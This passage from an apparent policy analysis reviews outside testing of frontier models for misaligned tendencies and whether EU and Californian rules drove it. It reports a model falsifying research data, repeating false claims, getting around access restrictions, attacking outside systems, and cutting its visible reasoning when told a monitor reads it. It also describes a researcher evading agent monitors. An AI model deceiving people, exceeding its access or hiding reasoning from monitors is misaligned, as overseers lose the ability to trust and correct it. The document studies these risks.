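| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI | Propensity: attacks on outsiders, sabotage. Capability: skills useful for evading monitors | Raw reasoning; limited time for the monitoring tests | OpenAI, then UK AISI on the attacks | Preparedness Framework |
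| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio | Capability: biology | Included a version trained not to refuse | OpenAI, in summary | Preparedness Framework |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Irregular | Capability: hacking | Isolated systems without public internet | OpenAI, in summary | Preparedness Framework |
| Google DeepMind: internal agents | METR | Misalignment risk | February–March 2026 | METR | Not applicable |
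| Meta: internal agents | METR | Misalignment risk | February–March 2026 | METR | Not applicable |
| xAI | Not in METR's pilot | – | – | – | – |

In its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic uses METR's testing to support the claim that the model's capability remains well below that of the company's researchers and engineers. For the risk of misalignment, it relies on its own August risk report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 divides the evidence in the same way. The November card for Mythos 5.2 included a METR report on the model's capabilities, according to Mowshowitz's commentary *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

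The two companies also differ in how visibly they refer to legal duties. Anthropic wrote in its June card for Mythos 5 that it had tested the model's risk under both its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary, and its Frontier Compliance Framework. The second name suggests that regulation shaped at least part of the assessment. OpenAI justified Astra's release under its Preparedness Framework, its own policy for dangerous capabilities.

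### GPT-6 Astra's outside tests

Apollo Research, which specialises in testing models for deception, examined a near-final version of Astra in six simulated environments. It looked for cases where the model misrepresented, left out or hid something that users or developers would consider important. OpenAI gave Apollo three days, and Apollo could read the model's reasoning on two of them. This is far less than the 20 business days the Code treats as suitable for most tests, though OpenAI may not have intended the evaluation to meet the Code's requirement for outside testers.

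In one environment, Astra worked on simulated research into the welfare of AI models. It falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), whereas its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. Apollo then added an explanation to the prompt of how inaccurate data would harm welfare. Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs of this version, although the earlier rate would have produced about 34 cases. The explanation clearly mattered, but the result doesn't show why. Astra may have avoided falsifying labels because of the harm, or because the extra text made it obvious that the exercise was testing accuracy.

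When Apollo asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims to a person or withheld a correction. This is also worrying, because a user who checked the data by asking the model could have been misled a second time.

Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour provided little evidence about whether Astra was aligned, because the testing period was short and the model often showed awareness of being tested. Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at a very high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the maximum setting.

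UK AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks produced a much higher rate of misbehaviour. OpenAI's own test on a similar theme shows why an outsider's choice of scenario matters. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark involved, and planted a second flag in nearby infrastructure that the model was not supposed to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that infrastructure in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did.

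Astra did attack in UK AISI's scenarios, which also involved difficult hacking tasks but gave it apparent internet access and outsiders to deceive. OpenAI could therefore have designed a fair test, reported it honestly and still missed the problem.

OpenAI acknowledged this limit six days after the release, when it expanded the card to explain that finding no failures in a test does not establish reliability elsewhere. It had also found failures in other testing. When Astra met an access error or a policy warning during office work, it tried to get around the restriction in 19% of runs, down from 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

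UK AISI also measured abilities that could help a model evade monitoring. Without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve about half of the competition mathematics problems with a difficulty rating of 30.9 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol could solve about half of those rated at 3.6 minutes. Astra also followed instructions about the form or content of its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are capability results, and UK AISI did not test whether Astra actually evades monitors. It also ran out of time for the more realistic tests in which the model works as an agent.

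These abilities make future propensity tests harder to interpret. Access to a model's reasoning is less valuable if the model can solve problems without writing any, or can choose what the reasoning shows. OpenAI found some sign that Astra would use this ability without being asked to. When OpenAI instructed the model to attack the planted infrastructure and told it that a monitor could read its reasoning but not its actions, Astra wrote much less reasoning, and a few successful attacks contained none. A monitor that could also see the actions caught every attack.

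Only Apollo and UK AISI looked for misbehaviour that nobody had asked for. Most of the other outside organisations tested capabilities or resistance to attackers. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio, a non-profit, tested biological knowledge and safeguards. Gray Swan, which builds tools for attacking AI systems, tried to hijack the model with planted instructions and estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios, down from 27.0%. Four private firms searched for ways around the safeguards.

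Even a good outside test may apply to a version of the model that customers never use. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with an earlier model's safeguards, but that UK AISI could not properly verify the final configuration. The version of Astra that Apollo tested was "near-final", and OpenAI called it representative. That is probably adequate if little changed afterwards, but outsiders have to take OpenAI's word that little did.

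### An Anthropic risk report and its outside review

Anthropic has also invited outsiders to review its whole argument that a model is safe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) examined the claim that sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see the material withheld from the public.

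METR did the same for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. It first reviewed the sabotage risk report dated 11 February, then a revised version that Anthropic sent on 3 March. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the revised version, describes Anthropic's case and the redactions, and assesses the evidence and reasoning. METR found that the report generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved it in places. It published both reviews with an account of how they differed, and promised a further one if the final public text changed in a way that affected its opinion.

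This kind of review can draw on much more evidence than a short test. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a similar report on Claude Mythos Preview, covers possible sources of misalignment, monitoring during training, and abilities such as keeping secrets and reasoning without leaving a readable trace. Verma and Tkeshelashvili point out that Anthropic described the model as both its best aligned and its greatest alignment risk. These can both be true if the model is much more capable and still has a small tendency toward misaligned behavior.

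However, a reviewer depends on what the developer knows. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, before either version of the report, but Anthropic discovered this only in August. The incident showed recklessness rather than sabotage, so it might not have changed METR's conclusion. But neither the report nor the review could cover it, and an outsider with access to the logs might have found the break-in months earlier.

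A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher played the part of a misbehaving model and managed to disable or evade the monitors with modest effort. Yet METR (2026) concluded that this would be very difficult for current models, because monitors that also had access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have detected the plan almost immediately. The exercise tested the safeguards and did not measure how often Claude would try to evade them.

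METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk from models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. The review concerned a different risk, but it is evidence that METR will criticise a company it depends on for access.

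After the summer's incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". These labels are not a precise scale, and the company's June card for Mythos 5 had already summarised the risk as "low".

Outsiders who have only the published card can do much less. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that in 43% of transcripts from its automated behavioural audit, the model's internal activity suggested that awareness of a test had influenced a specific choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. A reader cannot make that estimate without access to the model's internals, which an outside evaluator might have.

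### How company frameworks treat misalignment

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' frameworks as of December 2025. Only three, from Google DeepMind, xAI and the South Korean company Naver, list misalignment or loss of control among their main threats.

| Developer | Main threats in METR's comparison | How the company treats misalignment |
|---|---|---|
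| Google DeepMind | CBRN, cyber, manipulation, machine-learning research, misalignment | As a threshold, defined by capability |
| xAI | Malicious use, loss of control | As one of two main risks, with numerical thresholds |
| Anthropic | CBRN, AI research, cyber | As a separate assessment, in its risk reports |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | Through safeguards for highly capable models |
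| Meta | Cyber, chemical and biological | Not among the threats listed |

Google DeepMind defines each of its thresholds, including the one for misalignment, as the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way. A model therefore reaches the misalignment threshold once it could do serious damage if misaligned, whether or not it shows any propensity to do so.

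Anthropic's frameworks have changed since METR's comparison, which listed no misalignment category in the company's scaling policy. By June 2026, the card for Mythos 5 listed alignment risk among the areas Anthropic had assessed under that policy and its compliance framework.

OpenAI's framework ties safeguards against a model's propensities to a capability threshold. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the "Critical" level for hacking, which roughly means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems by itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model at this level needs safeguards against both misuse by people and unauthorised actions by the model. The company now also runs alignment tests that can block a model from internal use, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Under the framework, a less capable model with worse propensities might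 not require the same safeguards.

Capabilities are central throughout METR's account of how frameworks have developed. Its original August 2024 study found that every policy it examined used capability thresholds. The December 2025 edition lists nine common elements, including a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities, which appears in seven of the twelve frameworks. Propensity testing is not one of the nine. METR added relevant passages from the Code and SB 53 to this edition but did not try to establish which changes by companies the rules had caused.

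METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, shows more directly what the rules add. It draws mainly on the Code, and METR updated it in November 2025 to cover SB 53 as well. The August summary described monitoring after release as a way to detect misuse or hazardous capabilities. The November summary also names propensities, and it adds a section on reports about internal use and a promise to give outside evaluators access to reasoning traces. The risk tiers still start from capabilities, following the Code.

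The template shows what a company might write if it took the rules seriously. METR warns that the template is neither state of the art nor a recommendation, and no company has to adopt it.

### The model OpenAI did not release

The clearest case of a propensity result stopping a release came from a company's internal tests. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 28 September 2026) described OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

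No rule clearly required this decision. As a Signatory, OpenAI would have had to consider the alignment results, but the Code sets no maximum rate of deception. OpenAI could have added monitoring, argued that the remaining risk was acceptable and gone ahead, as a company with lower standards might well have done.

SB 53 could have mattered indirectly, because it requires a large developer to follow its published framework. If GPT-6.1 Astra was as good at hacking as its predecessor, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would have required strong safeguards against unauthorised actions, and releasing a poorly aligned model without them could have broken Californian law. OpenAI would still have been enforcing a standard it wrote itself. The White House Accord, which the company signed the day after the Reuters report, is voluntary.

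OpenAI had already delayed the original Astra. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused some frontier training for two weeks to strengthen security, monitoring and alignment standards, and held back certain larger runs for longer. *Path to Astra* attributes these decisions to the incident and the Preparedness Framework and mentions no legal duty. The law may still have influenced them, since a company may prefer to present a delay as its own choice.

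### Did the rules cause the outside tests?

Outside propensity tests began before the Code and SB 53, so neither can explain why the practice started, though they could have helped it continue or grow. In December 2024, seven months before the Commission published the Code, OpenAI's system card for its o1 model included tests by Apollo Research of whether the model would scheme against its developers. Anthropic reported in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that Apollo had advised against releasing an early version because it deceived so often.

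Outside propensity testing has grown in some respects. METR's first review of an Anthropic sabotage report came in October 2025, about three months after the AI Act's duties took effect, and its pilot across four companies followed in early 2026. By then, outsiders had moved from testing a single model to examining a company's whole safety case and the agents it uses internally. In other respects, there is little sign of the Code's influence. Apollo had only three days with Astra, even though the model came out a month after the Commission gained its enforcement powers.

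Participation in METR's pilot does not suggest that signing the Code makes developers more open to outside work on misalignment. Meta, which refused to sign, took part, while xAI, which signed the safety chapter, was not among the participants. But Meta is still subject to the AI Act, and METR may not have invited xAI. Five companies are far too few to separate the effect of signing from differences in size, culture or relations with evaluators.

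The frameworks also do not differ consistently by whether the developer signed the Code. xAI's covers loss of control and Meta's does not, as one would expect if the Code influenced them. However, METR's comparison also found no misalignment category in the frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic, two Signatories that have published some of the most detailed propensity results.

There is better evidence that the summer's incidents led to the newest tests than that the law did. OpenAI developed its planted-flag test after the Hugging Face breach, and UK AISI based its supply-chain test on attacks that models had recently attempted on real projects. Models had also become capable enough for bad tendencies to do serious damage, so companies had a reason to test for those tendencies whatever the law required.

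A simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate these causes. Most of the incidents came to light just before the Commission's enforcement powers began, so any change that autumn could reflect either the incidents or the new powers. The rules also influenced companies before enforcement began, because companies could anticipate both sets while legislators and the Code's drafters were still working on them. Only four months have passed since enforcement began, and some developers have released just one or two major models in that time.

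Published reports may also understate how much testing outsiders do. A Signatory can send an outside evaluator's full report to the AI Office and publish little or nothing about it, so the Code could have led to propensity tests that the public has never seen. The AI Office is much better placed to judge whether it has, since it could compare the Model Reports it received before and after August 2026 and count how many outside tests for loss of control measured what a model tends to do.
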